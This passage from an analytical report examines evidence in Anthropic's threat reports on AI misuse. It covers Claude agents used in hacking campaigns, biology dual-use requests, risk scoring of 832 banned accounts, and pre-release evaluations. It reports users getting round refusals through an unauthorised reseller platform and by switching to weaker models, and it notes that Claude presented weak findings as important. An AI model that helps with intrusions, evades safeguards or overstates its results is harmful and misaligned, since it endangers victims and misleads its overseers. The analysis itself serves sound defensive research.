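The severity of an attack depends on who the victim is, what the attacker takes and what the attacker does with it. Readers therefore can't judge the harm from how many actions the model took on its own, or the model's capability from how severe the harm was.

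Autonomy can still increase total harm, however, because it makes attacks cheaper. Suppose that an intruder has a 10% chance of extorting $5,000 from a small company, for an expected return of $500. The attempt isn't worth making if it takes $2,000 of skilled labour, but it is if agents reduce the cost to $100. An intruder who then tries 1,000 companies can expect to extort $500,000 from 100 of them, even though no single attack has become more severe. Anthropic makes the same argument without the numbers, saying that AI lowers the attacker's costs but leaves the payoff largely unchanged, which makes previously marginal targets worth attacking.

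### New flaws and familiar techniques

Anthropic states that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, as attackers have for years. But Anthropic's report also describes two actors who worked with flaws that nobody had publicly documented.

GTG-10007 found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. In a month, a separate workflow for examining network devices produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. GTG-50029 used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, to break into at least four sites.

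Anthropic's statement is consistent with these cases if "technique" means a general type of attack, since an attacker can find a new flaw and exploit it with a known type of attack. This distinction is useful to defenders because familiar precautions, such as limiting what each account can reach, still help. But the statement can mislead readers who take "no novel technique" to mean "no impressive ability", because finding an unknown flaw in a widely used security product is one of the harder tasks in hacking.

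The strength of this ability is uncertain. The "possible" zero-days may include false alarms, and Anthropic doesn't say how many were confirmed by testing. Claude had already presented weak findings as important ones in the GTG-1002 campaign. The flaws in the security product are better evidence because the group reproduced them, although Anthropic doesn't mention whether the maker confirmed them. GTG-10007 also tried to exploit devices at several government organisations, targeting the kind of network device it had been studying, but Anthropic reports no successful break-in from these attempts.

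The exploit for the WordPress flaw clearly worked on real sites, but how much Claude contributed is uncertain. Anthropic says the hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug the attack code, but doesn't say whether Claude or the hacktivist found the flaw.

Google Threat Intelligence Group has reported a case with the opposite gap. It found criminals preparing to use a zero-day in a popular administration tool and worked with the tool's maker to disclose it, so the flaw is well established. But Google had no record of the criminals' conversations with a model. It inferred from the style of the code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score, that AI had helped, and it had high confidence in that inference. A complete case would need evidence of the model's part, which a developer can often provide, as well as evidence of the flaw, which an outside investigator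 can often provide.

### Speed, scale and depth

The three measures by which Anthropic judges uplift all need a baseline, and the report gives almost none.

In one case, thieves went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. That speed might be ordinary for an experienced intruder with a powerful token and a badly configured system to attack. ShinyHunters has a public record of large data thefts, so investigators might be able to compare its speed before and after it adopted AI, but Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

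Another problem with using scale as evidence of a model's ability is that ordinary software can also provide it. Another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The operation relied on conventional scanning software, and Anthropic doesn't say how much Claude contributed. The report also describes how deeply particular intruders got into systems, but it gives no measure for comparing cases.

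The claim that these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is therefore an expert judgement. It is plausible, particularly for GTG-50029. Within a few months, one person attacked dozens of organisations, wrote custom tools and built a search engine that could match tens of millions of leaked records to individuals. But Anthropic also argues that an operation's sophistication no longer reveals who is behind it. If that is right, investigators will find it harder to judge how skilled an actor already was, and so how much the model added.

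The dating fraud comes closest to having a comparison group. The studio mixed paid workers into the same feed as Claude's personas, at a ratio of about one to three, so its records might show whether people talked longer or spent more with the workers or with the personas. The comparison would be imperfect because the workers chose from replies that another model suggested and also made the video calls that Claude could not.

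Claude's personas handled about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or roughly 170,000 a day. If a worker could write one message a minute for eight hours, the studio would have needed about 350 people working every day to do the same. The studio evidently knew how to recruit workers, so it might have run a smaller fraud without Claude. Claude mainly provided cheap labour, and Anthropic says the operation used no novel form of model misuse. Chatbots were already known to be able to hold a friendly conversation in character.

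### What each case establishes

All five cases support the first two claims on the ladder, that the actor asked and that the model answered. The table covers the next three claims.

| Case | The output worked | The model did it without step-by-step direction | The actor could not have done it otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Yes | For malware repair and phishing; less so for intrusions | Unlikely for a state service |
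| GTG-50014 | Yes | For one theft, on Anthropic's word | Not shown |
| GTG-10007 | Yes for the intrusions; in the laboratory for new flaws | For flaw research and document collection | Not shown |
| GTG-50029 | Yes | For long stretches, on Anthropic's word | Plausible for one person at this scale |
| GTG-15001 | Yes for the conversations; income unknown | Yes, within a narrow job | Plausible at this scale |

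Some of these cases have more support from outside Anthropic than others. Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi part of GTG-20006's campaign in July 2026, which makes that part of the account more credible. Anthropic contacted victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates, so it could have checked the thefts against the victims' records, but it hasn't published what the victims found. The hacktivist published stolen data on the dark web, which other investigators could use to confirm the thefts, but not to determine how much of the work Claude did.

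Autonomy is most certain in the dating fraud, because no staff of ordinary size could have decided on each of 170,000 messages a day. That autonomy is also the weakest evidence of capability, since each message was easy to write. The hacking cases involve harder work, but the public evidence that nobody directed it is weaker.

None of the five cases establishes the final claim, that earlier tests had not shown the capability. Anthropic identifies the models in these cases only by family, and its report mentions Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 elsewhere, so the version used in each case is unclear. An agent's performance might be unsurprising for Opus 5 but well beyond what testers had seen from Opus 4.6.

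## Biological research cases: evidence of use, not of capability

An AI agent's logs can show that a computer break-in worked, but a model's logs rarely show whether its advice on biological research worked. A model can suggest an experiment, but people carry it out weeks or months later in a laboratory that the developer cannot see, and they may never tell the model what happened. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude, or tried to, for research that could also help someone build a biological weapon. It reported no experiment that tested Claude's advice in any of these cases.

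Biology is also *dual-use*, meaning that the same work can be used for good or harm. Research on how a virus escapes the immune system could lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus. A virologist who asks about immune escape usually has an innocent reason, unlike most intruders who copy a stranger's customer database.

A user's intent is hard to judge from their requests. Anthropic argues that someone who openly asks for a weapon is probably not very sophisticated, while a careful actor's requests look like ordinary science. The scientists making the requests may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "potential plots", but Anthropic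 does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

### The five cases

Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries, but it considered the locations or the institutions concerning. All five users reached Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it, or through resellers that hid the users' identities.

| Research | Claude model | Kind of help | Anthropic's judgement of uplift |
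|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Not named | Grant request blocked; later, editing of research documents | None stated |
| Bird flu | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Study planning, data analysis, interpretation and editing | Limited, mainly clerical |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Opus 5 | A complete grant application | None stated |
| Animal venoms | Not named | A catalogue of venom molecules and software for designing new ones | None stated |
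| Toxins | Not named | Redesign of toxins by computer, progress reports | None stated |

Anthropic says its dual-use cases range from organising documents to real research assistance and acceleration, but it gives a specific estimate of uplift only for the bird flu case.

The chikungunya case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for *gain-of-function* research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to an unauthorised platform that served dozens of life scientists. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's developer returned within days and began sending sensitive biology requests to other companies' models. Claude later edited documents from the chikungunya project.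 The requests with the most scientific content may therefore be in another AI developer's records.

In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers block such research on its stronger models, so the researcher used only the weakest ones. Anthropic examined the exchanges and estimated that Claude had provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. It said this was consistent with its view that Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 cannot perform expert-level biology research.

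This agreement weakly confirms that view. An experienced researcher might ask for help with data and editing because the model can do nothing harder, or because the researcher doesn't need help with the harder parts. To tell which, an analyst would need examples of difficult requests and expert opinions on the answers, and Anthropic published neither. The number of messages suggests that the researcher found Claude useful, but Claude could be useful without being able to do the harder parts.

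The two remaining projects had largely medical aims. The venom researcher wanted new painkillers and antidepressants, but the catalogue also covered molecules that can paralyse. The toxin researcher worked for a national programme and told Claude to keep descriptions of certain proteins vague in quarterly reports. The vagueness could be concealment, though scientists also protect unpublished work from competitors. Anthropic's classifier let most of this research through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from building known weapons and does not cover novel compounds with medical uses.

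These cases don't show how common such projects are. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Anthropic's argument about evaluations and cases

Anthropic argues that evaluations provide evidence of what a model can do but cannot show that anyone would use that ability to develop a biological weapon. Its cases are meant to supply some of that missing evidence. They show that scientists with links to states of concern want American models for dual-use research and make some effort to get access to them. But Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that Claude currently contributes to an imminent biological threat.

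Both halves of the argument are sound, but the cases add less to what evaluations show than Anthropic's introduction might suggest. Neither evaluations nor the cases show whether anyone would use a model to make a weapon. The cases establish only that people used Claude for research with possible harmful applications. They are better evidence about access. The chikungunya platform's customers cared enough about refusals that its developer built a way around them, which no laboratory test of the model could have revealed.

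According to the September report, tests showed that Opus 4, an older model, was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Yet a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) says that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4 and released it with stricter safeguards. These statements are compatible because the stricter safeguards concern people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. A model might help such people a lot while adding little to what a professional virologist can do.

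### What a grant application written in an hour shows

In the orthopoxvirus case, the most striking of the five, a reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft an entire application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the doses, the statistical plan and what to do if something went wrong. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and its report covers activity up to August, so this happened within about six weeks of the release.

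The case shows that Opus 5 can very quickly produce a document with all the parts of a grant application, but not that the science was good. Anthropic mentions no expert who graded the draft, no decision by a funder and no experiment based on it. It also doesn't say what material the customer gave Claude. Writing the draft from an earlier application and two years of laboratory notes would have required much less scientific ability than writing it from a single sentence.

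Fluent answers still need to be graded, because models can write about wrong ideas as confidently as right ones. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that more than a dozen experts had tested Claude Mythos Preview. Several concluded that it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that this impression might partly reflect people's difficulty in spotting errors outside their own field. The experts also found that the model stated speculative predictions as confidently as established steps. Anthropic acknowledged that, in its June tests of Mythos 5, reviewers found the model's protocols superficial until an expert refined them.

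A grant application is also easier to write than a working protocol, because it has to persuade reviewers that a plan is promising but can leave many practical details for later. Even winning funding would mainly show that the proposal compared well with others, and the success of the experiments would depend heavily on the people who did them.

Pre-release tests of Opus 5 do not show how good the draft was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports only automated biology tests for this model. The company skipped expert red-teaming and trials with human participants because it judged that Opus 5 did not exceed Mythos 5. Opus 5 scored 59% on a set of virology questions with images, while experts averaged 22%. It also reached Anthropic's threshold for notable ability on two longer virology tasks. These scores make it plausible that the draft contained sound biology.

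Opus 5 did much worse on a longer project. Anthropic asked models to plan and run a 24-hour campaign, on a $10,000 budget, to design 30 proteins that would attach to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, and delivered 17 unranked designs the first time and nothing the second. It kept getting stuck checking its own work. Two attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a model can answer expert questions well and still fail to finish a project. Writing an application in an hour seems closer to the bounded tasks on which Opus 5 did well, so the case doesn't suggest that the user got more from the model than the tests did.

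Anthropic has published laboratory results, the kind of evidence missing here, for legitimate protein design. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed proteins as well as leading human experts or better. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* gives a 40% success rate for Mythos Preview on one target, against 3.7% for entrants in an earlier competition. The two groups did not work side by side, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the laboratory tests settled which designs worked. About 60% of Mythos Preview's designs failed, even though the model had proposed all of them as candidates. Without an experiment, nobody can tell how much of the orthopoxvirus application would also fail.

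Opus 5's abilities matter beyond this case because Anthropic also uses it as a fallback. According to R&D World, when safeguards on the more capable Fable 5.1 flag a general user's life-science request, Opus 5 answers instead.

### Controlled trials in 2025 and 2026

The table gives four controlled trials from this period.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
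| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Internet only | 5.2% completed the core sequence with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Biologists with PhDs, 12 of them using this model | A written virology protocol, in 16 hours | Internet only; older Claude models | 4.3 fatal errors on average, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
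| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an AI expert | A plan to protect a crop from a disease, in 16 hours | Specialists and generalists, all with AI | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

Hong's and Zhang's trials used models of roughly the same generation, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, but got very different results. This is partly because Zhang's participants only had to answer questions and solve problems on a computer, while Hong's had to grow cells and handle equipment. The 95% interval for the improvement was 2.63 to 6.87 times in the computer tasks and 0.74 to 2.62 times for a typical laboratory task, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A large ratio can still leave novices with modest skill. If unaided novices answered 5% of questions correctly, a 4.16-fold improvement would bring them to only about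 21%. But Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also taken, with 15 to 30 minutes allowed the experts for each question.

The laboratory trial also suggests why a quick draft may be less valuable than it looks. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than those with only the internet, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, partly because the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. But Hong and colleagues also found that the AI group grew cells successfully about six days earlier, and that a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

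Anthropic has suggested that advanced models could become a source of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally learn from a teacher in the lab. The models of mid-2025 were not yet very good at providing it. Participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

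Trials of written plans can involve more dangerous subjects because nobody carries the plans out. In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and credited only Anthropic with such a trial. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift it found as notable, but point out that such trials had very few participants.

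The Mythos Preview trial is more useful for judging drafts because its graders checked each protocol for 18 specific errors, any one of which would guarantee failure. Anthropic reports that biologists who used Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet. But even the best protocol contained two fatal errors, so none would have worked as written. In five further runs, the model worked alone with extra tools and averaged 4.0 fatal errors. The biologists therefore seem to have added little to what the model could write alone, though the groups were too small to be sure.

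Anthropic's strongest evidence of expert-level help comes from the Mythos 5 exercise. Graders estimated that teams without AI would have needed 40 to 95 working days to produce similar plans, with an average of 72.5. The teams with AI took 16 hours, or two working days, so they were about 36 times as fast. If the estimate refers to one person's working days, the gain is about 18 times, because each team had two members. Both figures depend on the graders' estimate, since no team worked without AI. Anthropic says it could not test the biological designs from its pre-release evaluations in a laboratory, so these plans have the same weakness as the grant application, although independent experts graded them.

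### What trials and cases each miss

Researchers running a trial count failures as well as successes, and they set the task and the time in advance, so they can say what a result would mean before they see it. But a trial leaves out much of what a real project involves. Hong's participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they could use AI only during four-hour sessions.

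The misuse cases involve people with real projects, some of whom probably had the training, samples and equipment that the novices lacked. They worked for as long as they liked and combined several companies' models. Investigators can see what such people ask for. Trials can't reveal this because their organisers choose the questions.

None of the four trials compared experienced researchers' laboratory work with and without AI, which is the comparison needed to assess the bird flu and orthopoxvirus cases. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that existing evidence suggests experts mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, and seldom an ability they completely lacked. A grant application drafted in an hour fits that description well. Anthropic could test this further without a laboratory by having virologists grade the draft alongside applications written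 by people, without telling them which was which.

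## Counts across 832 banned accounts

Case reports can't show how common autonomous misuse is. Figures that Anthropic published in June 2026 come closer, at least for hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's count of more than 40 disrupted networks has no comparable breakdown.

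### How Anthropic built the dataset

Anthropic summarised what each account had done, and the researchers matched the methods in each summary to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. It sorts them into *tactics*, which are aims such as getting into a network or stealing data, and *techniques*, which are ways of achieving those aims. Together, the accounts covered all 14 tactics in the version the researchers used. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

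An observation seems to be one technique used by one account, no matter how often the account used it, because the mean of 16.7 observations per account is close to the median of 16 distinct techniques. If so, someone who asked once about stealing passwords counts the same as someone who asked every day for months.

The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned for hacking that year. The researchers picked the ones with enough detail to map, which probably favours accounts with long or busy histories over those Anthropic closed after a few requests. They also use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, although GTG-1002 alone had several accounts.

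### The ARiES score

Guru and colleagues gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, from 0 to 100. It is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill, links to known threats, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's ability to enable the harm, and the riskiness of the interface |
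| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

Claude grades the user's skill from the prompts and the tools used. Anthropic's safety classifiers and investigators assess the impact. The total places the account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

Security analysts traditionally multiply scores for threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack usually fails if any one of them is missing. Guru and colleagues add the scores instead, so that a zero in one doesn't hide the others. For example, if a criminal has Claude write working malware but hasn't yet used it on anyone, the account might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, which makes 60 by addition and zero by multiplication. The researchers also want to notice a beginner who means no harm but accidentally produces code that could spread from machine to machine.

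Adding up points makes sense for deciding which accounts deserve investigators' attention, but the researchers acknowledge that the resulting score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. At most 35 of the 100 points concern the model's contribution, and some of those depend on the interface.

### Many malware writers, few intruders

Most users wanted help preparing for attacks.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
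|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network. The four tactics the researchers associate with the later stages of an attack (privilege escalation, lateral movement, exfiltration and impact) made up 8.7% of all observations.

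More than half of the accounts sought help with collecting data from victims' machines, even though so few were working inside networks. This is probably because a programmer who asks Claude to write a password stealer is developing a program that collects data, so the account counts under both headings. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, the telecommunications company, draws on the first 11 months of the same data, covering 793 accounts. It confirms that Anthropic's mapping included both users who had the model write code for a technique and users who had it carry out the technique as an agent.

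The study therefore contains no direct count of autonomous operations. Lateral movement is the best substitute because it usually involves reacting to an unfamiliar network, but it can overcount or undercount them. Some of the 54 users may only have asked for advice, and an agent that uses a stolen login token to take files from a cloud service may never need to move between machines.

Even so, the counts give some idea of how often these accounts used AI to run attacks, which no single case could. About 80% of the accounts (some 666) misused Claude Code, the same agent that GTG-1002 used. At least 610 of those had no recorded lateral movement. These users had an agent that could run attacks, but most seem to have used it to write software. Running an attack with AI was rare among the accounts Anthropic documented up to March 2026, though it was common in the newer cases it selected for its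 September 2026 report.

### Skill and breadth as weak predictors

Attackers' skill and the number of techniques they used were only weakly related to risk in this dataset, although analysts often use both to judge how dangerous attackers are. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the other components of the risk score, so it accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with risk.

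Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, says these signals are weak because AI can do technical work for people who lack the skill. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, but these counts include only techniques for which people used Claude. An expert who already knows how to disguise a file has no reason to ask Claude for help, so the narrow gap doesn't show that beginners could now do nearly as much as experts.

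The way Anthropic found the accounts could also weaken the correlation. If it notices users who are obviously skilled or whose requests are obviously harmful, the data would be missing unskilled users with fairly harmless requests, and the remaining unskilled users would look unusually dangerous. Errors in Claude's grading of skill would weaken the correlation further. For example, Claude might mistake a user who pastes in an expert's instructions for an expert.

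ARiES gives more points for using Claude Code or the API, which let software send requests automatically, than for using the chat interface. Yet accounts that used only chat had about the same risk profile as accounts that used only Claude Code or only the API, so they must have scored more points on other factors. This may also be a selection effect, perhaps because Anthropic doesn't notice a chat account unless it is alarming in other ways.

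Lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole dataset. Part of this gap probably comes from how accounts are scored, since a classifier or investigator would tend to assign more impact to someone working inside a victim's network than to someone writing code outside it.

### What ATT&CK did not record

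GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, but it used only 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk actors had a comparable profile, and several low-risk ones used more than 30 techniques.

Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffold that let Claude chain the techniques together. The version of ATT&CK they used had no category for an AI that runs a whole sequence of attack stages, decides during an attack where to go next, or acts without human intervention. Analysts could give the same list of techniques to a break-in where a person typed every command and one where an agent chose every command. ATT&CK could therefore miss important features of the 13,873 observations, even though all of them fitted its categories.

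Their explanation for the perfect score is incomplete. To reach 100, GTG-1002 also needed full marks for threat and impact, which a suspected state group that broke into government systems might have earned with much less autonomy. The score combines several reasons for concern, so it can't show that autonomy was the decisive one.

Anthropic has discussed new categories with MITRE, the nonprofit organisation that maintains the catalogue. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) shows that the catalogue has changed quickly since the study. In April, MITRE split the tactic for avoiding detection in two, so the 84.4% figure is not directly comparable with a count based on the new version. The April release also added techniques such as "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services", according to SCYTHE, a security company. In October, MITRE added more techniques that it describes as AI-focused and AI-enabled,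 and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

Better categories will improve future counts only if the short summary of each account's activity records whether the model, the scaffold or a person chose each step.

### Whether the rise shows growing capability

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. If each half contained about 416 accounts, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would be roughly 16 to 29 percentage points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

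Nearly all of the increase was from low to medium. Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in its version of the data, or at most seven, were high or critical. The increase may have required only a small shift in scores. Close to half of all accounts were rated medium or higher, so the boundary between low and medium is probably near the middle of the distribution, where many accounts have similar scores. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about six points would be enough to produce the change.

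Guru and colleagues take the rise as a sign that AI is making it easier for attackers to run sophisticated operations, but they concede that better detection may have contributed. A short calculation shows how much detection would have had to improve to account for the whole rise.

Call accounts rated medium or above "higher-risk". The odds are the number of higher-risk accounts divided by the number of low-risk ones, and the odds in the dataset depend on two things:

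observed odds = true odds × (*h* / *l*)

Here *h* is the chance that Anthropic catches a higher-risk account and describes it in enough detail for the study, and *l* is the same chance for a low-risk account. The observed odds of an account being higher-risk were 33.5/66.5, or 0.504, in the first half and 56.1/43.9, or 1.278, in the second, about 2.5 times as high. If *h*/*l* also became about 2.5 times as large, the observed share would have risen from 33.5% to 56.1% without any change in the people misusing Claude.

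For example, suppose 10,000 accounts misused Claude in each half, 3,350 of them higher-risk. If Anthropic caught and described 10% of each kind in the first half, the dataset would contain 335 higher-risk and 665 low-risk accounts. If in the second half it caught and described 10% of the low-risk accounts but 25.4% of the higher-risk ones, the dataset would contain about 851 higher-risk and 665 low-risk accounts. The higher-risk share would rise from 33.5% to 56.1%.

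The higher-risk share would rise by the same amount without any improvement in detection if Anthropic still documented 10% of higher-risk accounts but only about 4% of low-risk ones, perhaps because its investigators had less time for routine cases.

Smaller changes in detection would explain part of the rise. The next table assumes that Anthropic was as likely to document one kind as the other in the first half, so the true share in that half was 33.5%.

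| Increase in *h*/*l* between the halves | True higher-risk share in the second half |
|---|---|
| None | 56.1% |
| 1.5 times | 46.0% |
| 2 times | 39.0% |
| 2.54 times | 33.5% |
| 3 times | 29.9% |

A 2.5-fold change is large but plausible. The second half began around September 2025, when Anthropic discovered GTG-1002, and finding a major AI-run attack gave the company good reason to look for others. Agents also leave detailed records of the commands they run, so as more people misused Claude Code as an agent, more of the serious cases may have had enough detail for the study.

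Risk scores could have risen even if Anthropic caught the same kinds of people. Verizon lists the number of detection hits as one input to the risk rating. Behaviour that triggered two alarms in April 2025 might have triggered five in January 2026 after Anthropic added new detectors, making the account look riskier.

The researchers' best reply is that users' requests changed too. From the first half to the second, searches for valid accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. This fits their view that AI use was moving into live operations. But intruders' techniques would also have become more common in the data if Anthropic had become better at catching intruders, so the changes are not independent evidence of a shift among attackers.

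These changes also look small compared with the jump in risk ratings. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the researchers describe the small share of late-stage tactics as stable. Whatever moved so many accounts into the medium tier had little effect on the overall mix of techniques. It could have been greater autonomy, since ATT&CK had no category for that, or more sensitive classifiers.

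Guru and colleagues also write that more people are using AI for cyber operations, but the accounts in the study are poor evidence for this. Verizon's version covered 793 accounts over 11 months, an average of 72 a month, and the twelfth month added only 39. Anthropic may not have finished analysing the latest bans, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline, but it shows how much the totals depend on the investigators' own work.

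The rise in risk is so far only weak evidence that Claude has become more capable. Even if the increase is real, users may have learned to use Claude better or found better scaffolds, and the study doesn't break its results down by model version. Anthropic could check whether the increase is real by running its latest classifiers on the records from early 2025, and by having people score a sample of accounts from both halves without knowing the dates. If the gap remained, Anthropic could look for jumps in risk after each new model's release.

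### Missing successes and denominators

The counts do not include success rates. They show that 560 accounts used Claude for malware development, but not how many of the programs worked or infected anyone's computer. Guru and colleagues also don't separate the requests that Claude fulfilled from those it refused.

The study also gives no count of everyone who might have appeared in it. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement could have come from 1,000 people misusing it for hacking, a rate of 5.4%, or from 100,000, a rate of 0.054%. Anthropic could at least publish how many accounts it banned for hacking in the same period.

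The data also omit attackers who avoid Claude. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's commentary, argues that the data therefore probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. This is reasonable, although at least one capable group, GTG-1002, did use Claude. Leaving out accounts with little detail could instead make serious misuse look more common than it is.

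Mishcon de Reya also treats the study as evidence that AI lets unsophisticated attackers work at the level of far more capable ones. The researchers report more low- and mid-skill users in live operations, but they do not say how many of the 54 had little skill. They also had no comparison group without AI.

All the ratings come from Anthropic's staff, its classifiers and Claude. An outside team could re-score a sample of anonymised summaries and report how often its ratings matched, which would show whether people outside Anthropic apply its "medium risk" label the same way.

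### Verizon's comparison with real breaches

Verizon used Anthropic's classifications of the accounts without rescoring them. It compared them with two sources that Anthropic did not control: Verizon's own collection of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, and ATT&CK's list of known malicious software and hacking tools.

Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, and exploiting software flaws made up 32%. Verizon found that phishing accounted for 16% of breaches, the same as the year before, though one might expect that share to grow if AI had made phishing much more effective. Verizon suggested that better-written messages might not be enough to fool more organisations.

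This is useful outside evidence, but a share of breaches isn't a success rate. Phishing could have become more effective without its share rising if other methods grew just as fast, and nobody counted the messages that failed. The two periods also overlap by only about eight months. Verizon says the breaches it studied took place between November 2024 and October 2025, so they cover little of the half-year in which Anthropic saw the higher ratings.

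Exploiting software flaws became more common and was the starting point in 31% of breaches. Verizon found this concerning because AI coding tools can help people write attack code. But Verizon doesn't know how many of those attackers used AI, so the increase can't be attributed to the models.

Verizon also checked whether attackers were using AI for unusual techniques. For each of 9,897 observations, it counted how many known programs already used the same technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by at most one known program. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already knew how to detect.

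The evidence supports that conclusion well for the choice of technique, but the test can't measure how hard the work was. GTG-10007's work on previously unknown flaws could look ordinary by this measure if many known programs also exploit flaws. An agent that carried out an entire attack by itself could also look ordinary if each step was familiar. Verizon acknowledged that the more novel cases involve agents that link several stages of an attack or make decisions about targets. It also warned that AI was improving so fast that its assessment might be out of date by publication.

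## What controlled tests had shown about the same models

Verizon could check whether attackers' techniques were new, but not whether a model did more of the work than its developer had expected. Checking that requires test results from before the attack, ideally for the same version of the model. Developers seldom name the version, so in most cases the closest match is test results for the models available at the time.

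### Results on record before the 2025 attacks

Most early tests of hacking ability used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver receives a deliberately flawed program or website and has to find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. These challenges are easy to score, but most test a few skills in isolation, and the solver rarely has to work through a whole network.

Little has been published about controlled tests of GPT-4. When OpenAI compared five state-linked groups' use of GPT-4 with its earlier red-team tests in February 2024, it gave the testers' conclusion but no tasks, scores or numbers of attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the models of 2023 could complete apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year's experience. That supports OpenAI's low estimate of what GPT-4 added. But tests of that generation could still miss a lot. The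 Project Naptime scaffold brought out an ability in GPT-4 Turbo that earlier testing had missed, and none of the hacking groups OpenAI reported in 2024 seems to have found it. So although the tests and the cases agreed in February 2024, both may have understated what the model could do.

Anthropic published much more about Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which it released in May 2025. Irregular, a security company that tested them with Anthropic, gave each model 48 challenges, including attacks on websites, cryptography and networks. Opus 4 solved 31 and Sonnet 4 solved 25, according to the company's *From Scripts to Strategy*. In July, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) described Opus 4 as much better than earlier models at attacks with several steps. The model still had trouble keeping to a long plan when it met an unexpected obstacle.

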